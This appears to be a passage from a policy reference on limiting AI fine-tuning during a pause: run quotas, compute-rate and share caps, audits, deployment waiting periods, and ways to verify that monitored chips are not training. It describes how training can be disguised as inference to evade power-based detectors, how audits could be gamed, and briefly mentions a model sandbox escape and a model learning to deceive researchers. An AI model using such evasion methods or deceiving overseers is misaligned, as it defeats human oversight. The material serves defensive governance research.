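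All these totals become less restrictive as methods improve, just as a fixed cap does. A pause may also need a way to relax them deliberately. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes a simple way to relax an agreement, which is to raise a compute limit once certain conditions hold. A lineage budget could be raised in the same way. The quota of four runs is equivalent to a budget that grows by 4 × 10^23 FLOP each quarter of the pause. A stricter pause could set one total at the start and raise it only after developers had met agreed safety conditions.

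### Who holds the quota

If every company gets four runs a quarter, anyone who wants more can set up another company. A treaty could make a parent company and its subsidiaries share one quota by borrowing the California Legislature's definition of an affiliate, which covers any person who controls, is controlled by or is under common control with another, even through intermediaries. California uses the definition to add up revenue, but it would work equally well for quotas. Independent companies that cooperate closely would still get separate quotas, and the total number of runs allowed would still grow with the number of companies. If 50 companies used all their runs, they would carry out 800 a year.

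A quota for each model would prevent companies from pooling their runs on the same weights, but a company with ten models would get ten quotas. Open-weight models also have no obvious party to hold the quota. If the makers of 80,000 Llama derivatives had to share four runs a quarter, the first few large users would take them all. For these models, limiting the cumulative compute of each derivative separately makes more sense. Many people could then fine-tune the same base model, but there would be a limit on how much anyone could train a single version of it.

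A national quota fits a treaty best, since governments sign treaties and can answer for violations. Each government would have to divide its runs among companies, and it might well favour a national champion or its own military. Equal quotas for the United States and China would also leave fewer runs for each company in the country with more leading developers. But without a national quota, either government could increase its total number of runs by licensing more companies and still comply.

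The simplest workable arrangement is probably a quota for each company and its affiliates, a national ceiling on total runs, and a cumulative compute limit for each lineage. The lineage limit matters most for limiting capability. A regulator that could enforce it perfectly would need the other two mainly to restrict large-scale experiments.

### Unused runs and urgent repairs

A quota that resets on fixed dates allows twice the permitted number of runs within a few days around each reset. With a quota of four runs per calendar quarter, a developer could do four runs in the last two days of March and four more in the first two days of April. Applying the quota to any 90-day period instead prevents this.

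Unused runs are harder to deal with. If a developer can save them, it will have 16 after a year without training, which 10,000 H100s could complete in under five days. If it can't, it has a reason to use every run before it expires, including runs nobody needs. Letting developers carry over a single run is a reasonable compromise. Letting them sell runs would be worse than letting them save runs, because the companies with the best models would pay the most, and training would concentrate at the companies where a pause most needs to prevent it.

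A developer may have used its last run of the quarter when someone finds a serious flaw in a deployed model. Most repairs would be below a floor of 10^22 FLOP and wouldn't count as runs. For larger repairs, inspectors could decide within a day or two whether to lend the developer a run from the next quarter. The developer would have to start from the deployed weights, show inspectors the data and the test that revealed the flaw, and let them test the repaired model for unexpected gains in capability. The repair would still count toward the limit on the lineage's cumulative compute, so a developer couldn't avoid that limit by calling a run a safety fix. If the repair would exceed the limit, inspectors could approve a one-off increase, but only after the developer had taken the flawed model out of use or restricted access to it.

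The conditions for such a loan shouldn't be too narrow. The California Legislature's definition of a critical safety incident includes loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. Neither the Hugging Face break-in nor the September escape from OpenAI's sandbox is known to have injured anyone, but both exposed problems that a developer should be able to fix without waiting for the next quarter.

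## Limits on the speed of training and on its share of a company's compute

Run quotas and lineage budgets both need someone to decide which pieces of training belong together. A rate cap avoids that question by limiting how fast a developer may train, in FLOP/s or in number of chips. If all of a developer's training together never exceeds R FLOP/s, then over a period of T seconds

C_total ≤ R × T

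and it makes no difference how anyone counts the runs. The developer can split the work into a thousand pieces, restart it after every crash, branch it or merge the results, and the total still can't exceed R × T. This holds only if the cap covers everything the developer trains. If it applies to each data centre separately, a developer with ten data centres can use ten times as much.

### From 16 chips to 100,000

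The 16 H100s that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored perform 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s together at peak speed. At that rate, they would reach the three thresholds in MIRI's draft in about a week (10^22 FLOP), 73 days (10^23 FLOP) and two years (10^24 FLOP). At 40 per cent of peak speed, which is more realistic, they would take about 18 days, six months and five years. These figures and the other training times in this section were calculated for this reference.

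A rate cap of 5 × 10^16 FLOP/s, the average speed under the previous section's quota, would allow the same total compute but spread it out. Each run of 10^23 FLOP would take more than three weeks, however many chips the company owned. Inspectors would have time to test checkpoints, and the developer would wait longer to learn from each attempt. The cap would barely delay small repairs. For example, the alignment repair to Claude Opus 4.8 would take about 45 minutes.

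A developer also gains little by training for longer. Epoch AI estimates that training runs longer than about nine months are not economically worthwhile. In nine months, 16 H100s at 40 per cent of peak perform 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, which is little more than one run at MIRI's post-training limit. If a pause also slowed research, longer runs would become worthwhile.

A rate cap, like a per-run cap, becomes less restrictive as methods improve. It also has to cover the chips that generate rollouts, or it will restrain RL much less than it appears to.

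Two published plans set limits in FLOP/s, and both limits are far too high to slow fine-tuning. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti et al., 2025), a plan to protect humanity from extinction by AI for at least 20 years, has a ceiling of 10^19 FLOP/s and requires licensing above 10^17, according to a comparison in *How to Catch a GPU*. The same comparison lists a ceiling of 10^20 FLOP/s and a licensing threshold of 10^18 for Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*.

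But Aguirre's limit of 10^20 FLOP/s applies to an AI system's outputs, not its training. He defines the rate as the compute used to produce the next output divided by the time since the last one. For a model that is serving users steadily, this is roughly the speed of the cluster it runs on. He wants to stop a single system from thinking too fast. He limits training to a total of 10^27 FLOP, and also proposes that any tightly connected cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP/s should need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing.

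The table shows how long training would take at each speed, including the 10^20 that Aguirre didn't intend for training.

| Speed | H100s at peak | 10^23 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s | 16 | 73 days | 2 years | 2,000 years |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | 100 | 12 days | 116 days | 317 years |
| 10^18 FLOP/s | 1,000 | 28 hours | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10^19 FLOP/s | 10,000 | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | 3.2 years |
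| 10^20 FLOP/s | 100,000 | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 116 days |

A cap of 10^19 FLOP/s would make a frontier pretraining run very slow, but a developer could still do eight fine-tuning runs of 10^23 FLOP in a day. A cap meant to restrain fine-tuning has to be around 10^16 or 10^17 FLOP/s.

Any such limit must also specify a number format. Aguirre equates 10^18 FLOP/s with about 1,000 H100s or about 100 of Nvidia's newer B200s doing inference. This implies 10^16 FLOP/s per B200, around four times the chip's speed in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training.

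Regulators could cap the rate of training by limiting the number of chips or by what Aguirre calls metering, in which chips stop after a set amount of training until the governor renews their licence. If the governor licensed another 10^22 FLOP every week, a cluster of any size would average the speed of 16 H100s running at full speed. A cluster of 10,000 H100s could still use its weekly allowance in 42 minutes, so each instalment would have to be small to stop developers from working in bursts.

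### Slower cables between racks

A regulator could instead slow down the network between chips. In a large training run, many racks of chips each process part of a batch. For each update, they have to exchange gradients, the numbers used to adjust each weight. During inference, a rack only needs to receive and send text.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* (Clymer, 2026) looks at how to exploit this difference. Governments could have the fast cables between racks, which carry about 400 GB/s, unplugged, leaving ordinary connections of about 100 MB/s, which are 4,000 times slower. Or they could install simple devices that limit each rack to 100 KB/s, which is 4 million times slower. Clymer thinks both are possible with a year's preparation.

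Even 100 KB/s is enough to serve customers who only need text. Google had roughly 3 million H100-equivalents in late 2025 and processed 480 trillion tokens a month. That averages about 6,000 tokens a second, or about 20 KB/s, for a rack of 100 H100-equivalents.

To see how these limits affect training, suppose a developer spreads a run over several racks and makes 1,000 updates. The gradients for each update take up 100 GB with full fine-tuning of a 50-billion-parameter model, or 400 MB with a LoRA adapter 0.4 per cent of that size. The table gives this reference's own estimates of the time the racks would spend sending uncompressed gradients.

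| Gradients sent at each update | At 400 GB/s | At 100 MB/s | At 100 KB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, 100 GB | 4 minutes | 12 days | 32 years |
| LoRA, 400 MB | 1 second | 1.1 hours | 46 days |

Developers would find ways to send less data. Clymer thinks they could compress gradients about 100-fold with little loss, which alone would cut the 32 years to four months. They could also let each rack train separately for a while and then merge the results. He cites work by Google that reduced the number of exchanges about 2,000-fold with minimal harm to the model.

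More importantly, a small fine-tuning run doesn't need more than one rack. In *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, Lucid Computing, which sells verification technology, proposes giving each group of machines only the memory and network speed that inference needs. To serve a model the size of Claude Fable, which the company estimates at 6 trillion parameters, a group might be one rack of 72 GB200 chips with 13.5 TB of high-bandwidth memory. At 40 per cent of peak, such a rack performs about 7 × 10^16 FLOP/s. It could do a run of 10^22 FLOP in less than two days and one of 10^23 FLOP in 16 days, without sending gradients to another rack.

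Limiting memory would help a little. Full fine-tuning commonly takes about 16 bytes per parameter, because the chips have to hold gradients and running averages as well as the weights. A model with 6 trillion parameters would therefore need 96 TB, far more than the rack has. But DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, needs only 10.7 TB and would just about fit. With LoRA, even the 6-trillion-parameter model might fit, since its frozen weights take up 6 TB at one byte each and the adapter adds little. A regulator can't shrink the memory much further without making the model impossible to serve.

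A bandwidth limit works like a cap on fine-tuning speed, set at one rack per model. A rack running all year could use 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP to fine-tune a single model, which is 23 times MIRI's post-training limit. The company could fine-tune a different model on each of its other racks at the same time.

RL can spread over many racks even with slow cables, because much of it is inference. Rollouts are text, so the racks that generate them can send them to the one rack that updates the weights. Sending the new weights back to all the other racks is harder. At 100 KB/s, a 3 GB part of a model would take about eight hours to send, and a 400 MB adapter would take 67 minutes. Developers now update the model every few minutes during RL, but Clymer expects that a delay of a few hours wouldn't do much harm, especially as rollouts are getting longer.

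Clymer concludes that bandwidth limits alone might barely slow training, particularly RL, and that governments would also need to check what the chips are computing. He also worries that research could continue with small models. A developer could train a model the size of GPT-3 on every rack every few hours, and only the results of each experiment would have to leave the rack.

Bandwidth limits would therefore suit a pause that stops large pretraining runs but exempts fine-tuning, which is the kind of pause Kaplan objects to.

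### A percentage of the company's compute

The same limit in FLOP/s would restrict Google far more than a start-up. A share cap adjusts to the size of the company by limiting the fraction of its compute that may go to making models more capable. If F(t) is the combined speed of all the company's chips at time t and s is the permitted share, the company may train and experiment at a rate of up to s × F(t). A share cap is therefore a rate cap that rises whenever the company buys more chips.

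The most detailed version comes from the AI Futures Project. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies publish how they use their compute, let an independent auditor check the figures, and then move compute away from capabilities research. The paper's two example allocations are not measurements of any real company.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
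| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research and training | 64% | 19% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Some of the compute that serves customers also improves a company's models, because the company trains on customers' conversations or paraphrases of them. If that compute counts as capabilities work too, the total share of compute used for capabilities falls from 66 per cent to 20. Most of the freed compute goes to customers, so the company would earn money from chips it had been using for research. This is a big advantage over a plain rate cap, which could leave expensive chips idle.

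However, even a strict share cap would allow a huge amount of fine-tuning. A company with 3 million H100-equivalents, as Google had in late 2025, could use 450,000 of them for capabilities work under a 15 per cent cap. At 40 per cent of peak performance, these would finish a run of 10^23 FLOP in nine minutes. The company could also put its whole allowance into RL on one model, so a share cap would slow its research as a whole without protecting against any particular run.

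A limit on the share of compute a company spends on capabilities can even favour fine-tuning. Epoch AI points out that training models to reason often adds more capability per unit of compute than other kinds of post-training. A company that has to cut its capabilities compute by three-quarters will drop the least productive work first and keep the reinforcement learning that trains models to reason.

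### Logs, disclosures and audits

Under Dean and Larsen's plan, a company would record every job on its chips in a database, with the chip type, the time and the number of GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip working for an hour). For a research job, the entry would name the person responsible and point to the code and data. It would also list any AI agent that started the job and any further jobs it launched. For inference, the company would record the account, the model, the number of tokens and whether the output goes into training. It would also keep the transcript, unless the customer's contract forbade it.

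Those links between jobs are important for RL. A rack generating rollouts looks much like a rack serving customers, but in an honest database the rollouts appear as internal inference that feeds into training.

The company would then convert its different chips into a common unit, use both AI and people to sort the jobs into capabilities work and other work, and estimate how much compute was idle. Dean and Larsen suggest publishing the result every two weeks. Each report would explain the method, the likely error and anything the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects that the company had not classified as capabilities work, with larger projects more likely to be chosen.

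If 10 per cent of the compute in that category really went to capabilities, a sample of 30 would have a 96 per cent chance (1 − 0.9^30) of including at least one mislabelled project. If only 2 per cent did, the chance would be 45 per cent in one report but over 99.9 per cent across six months of reports. This calculation is again this reference's own, and it optimistically assumes that a reader can recognise a mislabelled project from the company's description of it.

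Dean and Larsen say their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They argue that with additional measures, auditors could keep the error to about 6 per cent despite those incentives. Nobody has tested this on a real company. Two of the loopholes that worry them most are compute that is not on the company's own books and capabilities work labelled as something else. A company could use either without telling an outright lie. They would first put the disclosures in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 already requires, then move them into financial reports, where false statements have worse consequences.

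An error of 6 per cent is small enough for a share cap. If the error were 6 per cent of a company's total compute, and all of it were hidden capabilities work, a company reporting 15 per cent would be using 21 per cent, or 1.4 times what it reported. That would speed up its research somewhat, but 21 per cent is still far below 66 per cent.

The same 6 per cent error is far too large for enforcing limits on individual fine-tuning runs. In a company with 3 million H100-equivalents, it amounts to 180,000 of them. At 40 per cent of peak performance, those chips could complete about 870 runs of 10^23 FLOP in the two weeks between reports, so an audit of compute shares can't replace checks on the runs themselves.

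Companies have begun to publish some of this information voluntarily. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes compute allocation as one of three measures, alongside how much AI research is done by AI and how well people oversee AI agents. The company plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations check such figures, with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, makes the simpler request that companies publish the training compute of each model. These figures would be more useful for limits on cumulative compute than for share caps, since they don't show how much compute went into experiments. But companies already have them and could release them at once.

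### Would a 15 per cent cap buy a year?

The AI Futures Project roughly estimates, in a blog version of the plan (Larsen and Dean, 2026), that a 15 per cent cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. By "intelligence explosion", Larsen and Dean mean the period when AI systems speed up AI research so much that humans can no longer control its progress. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the time to set up something more durable, such as MIRI's treaty.

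A simple model gives a similar figure, though it isn't their calculation. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which software progress depends on research labour L and research compute K:

progress ∝ L^0.55 × K^0.45

Lowering the capabilities share from 66 to 15 per cent would leave capabilities work with 23 per cent of its previous compute. Since 0.23^0.45 is about 0.51, progress would run at roughly half speed, and a milestone that was a year away would take about two years to reach.

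This assumes that labour stays constant. If AI agents do most of the research, the cap reduces labour too, because Dean and Larsen count inference for capabilities research as part of the capped compute. In the extreme case where AI does all the work and its output is proportional to its compute, both L and K fall to 23 per cent of their old level, and so does the rate of progress. A year's progress would then take more than four years. On this model, the cap becomes more effective as research becomes more automated, which is when it matters most.

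The cap might also have less effect than this. A company could choose its experiments more carefully, run smaller ones, or buy more chips. If its fleet tripled every year, a company held to 15 per cent would be back to its old amount of capabilities compute after about 16 months, though still far below what it would have used without the cap. The effect also depends heavily on the start date. The AI Futures Project's own forecasters expect AI that can outdo human AI researchers sometime in 2027, so a cap that began late that year might come after the event it was supposed to delay.

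The evidence that research depends heavily on compute is mixed. Evaluators at METR attributed 80 per cent of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli argues that the company would also have increased its research compute to supply its faster researchers, and that AI's share falls below half once this is counted. He takes this as a reason to restrict research compute.

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 pretraining innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the FLOP used to develop each one and the speed of the hardware. Among the innovations that took significant resources, these requirements doubled every year, which suggests that a cap would gradually become more restrictive. But after testing how compute caps would have affected these 36 innovations, he was sceptical of relying on caps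 alone.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) finds a much tighter link. In its model, halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of AI's time horizon (the length of the tasks it can complete). However, the model rules out an explosion driven by software alone, the case that most worries the AI Futures Project. It also models slower growth in compute, whereas a share cap cuts training compute once and then lets it grow as fast as the company's total compute.

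For this reason, a regulator might want to change the percentage over time. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that a full pause is a poor way to gain time in the periods when capabilities are most dangerous, and that adjustable limits on research compute are better.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, questions whether the compute for safety has to come from capabilities research. In the paper's economic model, a company can take it from customers instead, which leaves the dates of new capabilities unchanged. When the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 per cent, moving compute from customers to safety early lowers it to 51 per cent. Cutting capabilities research as well lowers it by less than one percentage point more. This isn't a strong argument against a share cap, because the model assumes a regulator who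 limits how long any capability may be delayed, and so can't show what a long delay would achieve. The result also depends on how much a unit of compute improves safety, which nobody knows.

### Is it safety work or capabilities work?

A share cap requires separating capabilities work from everything else, but fine-tuning can be both. Training a model to ignore commands hidden in web pages makes it safer, but also means that customers can trust it with longer tasks. Training it not to cheat on coding tests may also make it a better programmer. A single RL run can mix safety tasks with coding and science problems, all changing the same weights. The log would contain one GPU-hours figure for the whole run, and any rule for dividing it up would encourage companies to pad their runs with safety tasks.

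Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that slows progress when regulators restrict the activities it covers, works even if companies relabel their projects, and lets reasonable experts agree on most cases. They note that counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work would be the simplest way to meet these criteria. They prefer a narrower definition because it leaves compute for safety research and for customers, and because public access to the models spreads power and knowledge of what they can do. They would count doubtful cases as capabilities work. If the definition were still too hard to apply, they suggest dropping the exemptions for narrow safety work, narrow product development or both.

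Dean and Larsen likewise count any work that improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety, so most fine-tuning would count.

The simplest solution, which is this reference's own suggestion, is to count all fine-tuning as capabilities work. This would hardly slow safety work at a large company. If 450,000 H100-equivalents were allowed for capabilities work, the repair to Claude Opus 4.8 would occupy them for less than one second, and even a safety experiment of 10^24 FLOP would take only an hour and a half. The rule would slow safety work much more at a developer with 1,000 H100s. Its 15 per cent would be 150 chips, and the same experiment would occupy them for more than six months. But a share cap would presumably apply only to the largest companies.

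Counting safety work toward the limit weakens the incentive to do it, since each hour spent on it would be an hour less for improving the product. A minimum share for safety research would partly correct this, though regulators would then have to decide what qualifies. A company would still gain less from mislabelling a project as safety research, because the safety minimum wouldn't increase its capabilities allowance.

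Westover and Sheffield treat activities that use very little compute as negligible, regardless of how they are classified. This rule is sensible for calculating a percentage, but it is harder to defend for fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues' agents used only about 10^20 FLOP per problem in their alignment research, so a company could do a great deal of such research without changing its reported share by a tenth of a percentage point.

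### Making companies wait before they use a new model

A rule could make companies wait before they use a new model for AI research, instead of limiting their compute. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) compare share caps with such waiting periods and with freezes, under which companies may never use models above a set capability level for AI research. They wrote partly in response to Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who prefers blocking internal use to moving compute around. They judge the cap to be about as good or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. A cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period has more effect in the long run, once AI does most of the research. The AI Futures Project, which suggested a wait of perhaps nine months, adds that waiting would delay the point at which a model could sabotage AI research or shape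 its successor to share its goals.

A waiting period doesn't limit fine-tuning, but fine-tuning can undermine it if the period starts too early. If the nine months begin at the end of pretraining, a company could spend all of them on RL and use the much stronger model on the day it finished. To prevent this, the waiting period has to restart every time the weights change.

But that discourages repairs. If a company finds that the model its researchers rely on has learned to deceive them, fixing the fault restarts the wait, and the company loses the use of the model for months. It therefore has a reason to leave the fault alone or hide it behind a filter. Regulators could let a model keep its original date after a small repair, provided tests showed no gain in capability.

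A waiting period is no easier to verify. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that auditors would still need a full account of a company's compute. They would have to check that no internal job used a restricted model, and that the company wasn't getting its research done through the version it sells to customers or through another company's model. A rule requiring approval before each training run would also require a full account, since an unapproved run could take place on chips the auditors don't know about. Lifland prefers a cap on research compute partly because delaying training runs alone would create the overhang described earlier.

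A California bill, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would use both methods. Senator Josh Becker introduced it on 8 December 2026, and Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Analyzing SB 27*. From April 2027, it would cap the share of compute that the largest developers may use for frontier AI research, including training, experiments and AI agents. It would also stop them from using a new model for that research until some time after its weights last changed. During the wait, they could still train the model, evaluate it, sell access to it and use it for safety and security. The bill doesn't yet specify the percentage or the length of the wait.

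Lifland and colleagues, who have advised one of the bill's sponsors, support it and think it might, on a quite optimistic estimate, gain a year or so. They also find several serious gaps. Independent checks on the compute figures would begin only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap. Until then, each developer would choose its own way of measuring its compute, and the regulator would have no power to audit it. A developer could also leave some of its research to start-ups, which the cap and the wait don't cover.

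Lifland and colleagues are most concerned about an exemption for models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, which they recommend removing or revising. Methods are improving so quickly that a new model below that level may already be better than the older, larger models that would be allowed after a wait of several months. The exemption is also very generous for fine-tuning. A developer could start from DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, add another 7 × 10^24 of RL aimed at AI research, and use the result the same day. The added RL would be 70 times the post-training limit in MIRI's draft.

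## Telling fine-tuning from ordinary use on monitored chips

Every limit described so far applies to training, so the body that checks a pause (the verifier) has to tell which chips are training models and which are serving customers. This is easier if the pause forbids all training, because the verifier can then check that each model doesn't change. That check doesn't work if the pause permits some fine-tuning. RL is especially hard to recognise because so much of it is inference.

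### What a verifier can observe

A verifier has four main kinds of evidence: the power the chips draw, the data moving through their cables, the contents of their memory, and the company's records of its computing jobs. The table is this reference's own summary of how they differ.

| Evidence | Pretraining | Supervised fine-tuning | RL | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power draw | A regular cycle, in step across thousands of chips | The same cycle on fewer chips | Looks like inference on most chips and like training on the rest | Follows demand, with no weight updates |
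| Traffic between racks | Constant, very large exchanges of gradients | The same, or none if the run fits in one rack | Text going one way and new weights the other | Mostly text |
| Memory | Weights, gradients and running averages | The same, but much less with LoRA | Training data on some chips, only a working model on others | Weights and current conversations |
| Job records | One huge job | A small job | Many linked jobs | Requests from customer accounts |

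Supervised fine-tuning differs from pretraining mainly in scale. Job records are the most informative evidence and the easiest to falsify. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) notes that cloud companies typically already collect many kinds of high-level data about their customers' workloads. It lists as open problems how to classify workloads from this data and how to do so when a customer is trying to mislead the classifier.

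### Recognising training from its power draw

A chip's power draw is harder to fake than a job record, and a verifier can measure it from outside the chip. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings. The recordings covered 17 open-weight models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each during inference and three kinds of training, as well as 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on models left out of its training data.

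The clearest sign of training is the weight update, a step that inference doesn't have. The chip probably spends most of this step moving numbers in and out of memory, so its arithmetic units have little to do and its power draw briefly dips.

Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training as inference in four ways, each of which slowed the training by between 28 and 69 per cent. They tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three. It caught three of the disguises at least 99 per cent of the time, but it caught the fourth, which used LoRA, only 48 to 88 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Adding a check for the power dip raised this to at least 98 per cent. LoRA is hard to spot because updating a small adapter takes very little time. It is also a cheap and popular way to fine-tune, so a limit on fine-tuning particularly needs to cover it.

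A lower-overhead approach uses the chip's own readings of its power, temperature and clock speed. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested this on 93 training workloads, 59 of them disguised, and 59 non-training workloads. Accuracy was about 98 per cent across nine types of chip, but detection fell to 43 per cent for the hardest disguise, which again used LoRA. The company's software also controls these readings, so it could send the verifier false or old ones. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, suggest taking the readings inside a secure part of the chip to give more confidence that they are genuine.

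These classifiers learn from examples of training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead built a detector that learns only from permitted work and flags everything else. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 running a small language model with 168 million parameters. The detector flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways it had no examples of. In a continuous test, it found all 188 hidden episodes of training, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

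The detector depends on a good recording of the permitted work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recording, the alarm was on for 99.97 per cent of idle time, so a verifier would notice the mistake immediately. But if a company secretly trains while the verifier is making the recording, the detector can later miss training, with no false alarms to reveal the problem. Verifiers can test for this by running known training and checking that the alarm goes off, though this doesn't expose every bad recording. Kimpson also did not test the detector against a company that adapts its disguise to evade it.

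One false alarm every 8.8 hours is very good for one chip, but a data centre with 100,000 such chips would produce about 11,000 an hour (this reference's own calculation). A verifier would have to ignore isolated alarms and investigate only when many neighbouring chips raised them at the same time. This works better for large runs than for a fine-tuning run on a single rack.

A single meter for the whole building would be much simpler to install. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) proposes a detector that tracks the slightly drifting rhythm of a large training run in the building's power draw. It models a data centre as one dominant workload with smaller training and fine-tuning runs in the background. This design is sensible for a pause on pretraining, but it treats fine-tuning runs as noise, and a quota or per-run cap on fine-tuning would need to count them.

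### Why RL is harder to recognise

Neither Gargiulo and Kulp nor Kimpson included RL among their workloads, and it would probably be the hardest kind of training for their methods to detect. By the earlier FLOP counts, inference makes up 77 per cent of an RL run's compute if the developer trains on one rollout token in ten, and 97 per cent if it trains on one in a hundred. On most of the chips in such a run, a power sensor would correctly detect inference.

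A rollout differs from a customer's request in which model produces it and where the text goes. After the first update, rollouts come from a changed model, and the chips need new weights every few minutes. The text goes to a training program, perhaps with a score, instead of to a customer. A power sensor can't tell rollouts from customer requests, so the verifier has to know exactly which weights are running and follow the output. Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that the effects of growing inference compute on AI governance depend crucially on whether companies use it to serve the public or as part of a larger training programme.

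### Checking that only approved models are running

Inference-only verification checks that everything coming out of the chips is the output of an approved model, so the verifier doesn't need to recognise training. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, written by Cankaya for MIRI, describes such a system for rival states that don't trust each other's hardware.

*AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a slowdown by the United States and China, relies on similar technology. Both countries would move nearly all their chips to licensed data centres that the other side's auditors could visit, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The monitoring technology would take one or two years to get ready.

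The process has six steps:

1. The developer calculates a hash of each approved model's weights. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if even one weight changes, and nobody can work out the weights from it. The verifier keeps a list of approved hashes.
2. Engineers put a tap on every cable connecting a group of chips (perhaps a few hundred) to the outside. The tap hashes the data passing through and sends only the hashes to the verifier, while the developer keeps the data.
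3. The developer records what the data was. One stretch might be the answer to a customer's question and another a file download.
4. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random, and the developer has to produce the data behind them. If the data is missing or doesn't match its hash, the developer fails the check.
5. In a sealed room at the data centre, trusted computers run the approved model on the recorded input and compare the result with the recorded output.
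6. The verifier investigates any output that the approved model doesn't reproduce, and any memory or computing capacity that the declared work doesn't account for.

Customers' conversations and the model's weights never leave the building. The trusted computers report little more than whether the sample passed.

Cankaya doesn't think two rival governments can build a chip that both of them trust. Researchers have shown that someone could sabotage a chip during manufacture in a way that is nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. The design therefore uses at least three sets of computers in the sealed room, one trusted by the developer's side, one by the verifier and one by a third party, and releases a result only if their outputs match. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to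 the taps, using processors trusted by different parties to check the hashes.

The trusted computers also have to reproduce the original output exactly, or almost exactly. This is hard because chips round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, which occasionally changes a word in the output. Cankaya's solution is to record the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how the developer divided the model between chips, and how many requests the chips processed together. He has demonstrated exact reproduction on a model with 4 billion parameters. Doing this for every model at a large company would be much more work, since a software update could break exact reproduction.

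The verifier needs surprisingly few samples. If a fraction p of the outputs is false and the verifier checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With 3,000 checks, the verifier has a 95 per cent chance of catching a developer that falsifies 0.1 per cent of its outputs. The number of checks needed doesn't depend on the data centre's size, so a small group of trusted computers can monitor a very large data centre.

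But sampling outputs can't detect a computation that sends nothing out. The sixth step is meant to catch such computations by comparing the chips' capacity with what the declared work needs. Clymer, in *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, thinks that accounting for more than 95 per cent of the computation would probably slow training substantially. For limits on fine-tuning, 95 per cent isn't nearly enough. By this reference's calculation, the other 5 per cent of a data centre with 100,000 H100s, running at 40 per cent of peak speed, could finish a run of 10^23 FLOP in 14 hours, and even 0.1 per cent could finish one in a month.

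The developer would have trouble using the resulting model, though. If it ran the model on monitored chips, the outputs wouldn't match those of the approved weights. Moving the weights elsewhere would also be slow. Cankaya expects that shielding and electronic noise could keep hidden signals below kilobits per second. At one kilobit per second, by this report's calculation, sending a 400 MB adapter would take 37 days, and sending DeepSeek-V3 at one byte per parameter would take 170 years.

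### What existed by late 2026

Most of this system was still in development in 2026. At a workshop that May, more than 100 researchers and engineers gave considerable attention to proving which version of a model is running. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* describes this as technically feasible with current methods and commercially useful, since customers also want to know which model they are getting. Anthropic has committed to building a prototype. Participants treated verifying training as a topic for future research.

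Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two practical projects. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot system with network taps and recomputation on a rack of H200s. Lucid Computing runs a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes what it finds, including failures.

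Amodo has also assessed progress on the 17 engineering projects that Plan A's approach needs. *Fides*, an open-source software test of the same ideas, reports the grades as 4 active, 6 not started, 7 not on track and 1 uncertain. These add up to 18, so one of the figures must be wrong, but at most a quarter of the projects were active. Work had not started on software that gives reproducible results during inference, and work on securing the computers that would do the checking was not on track.

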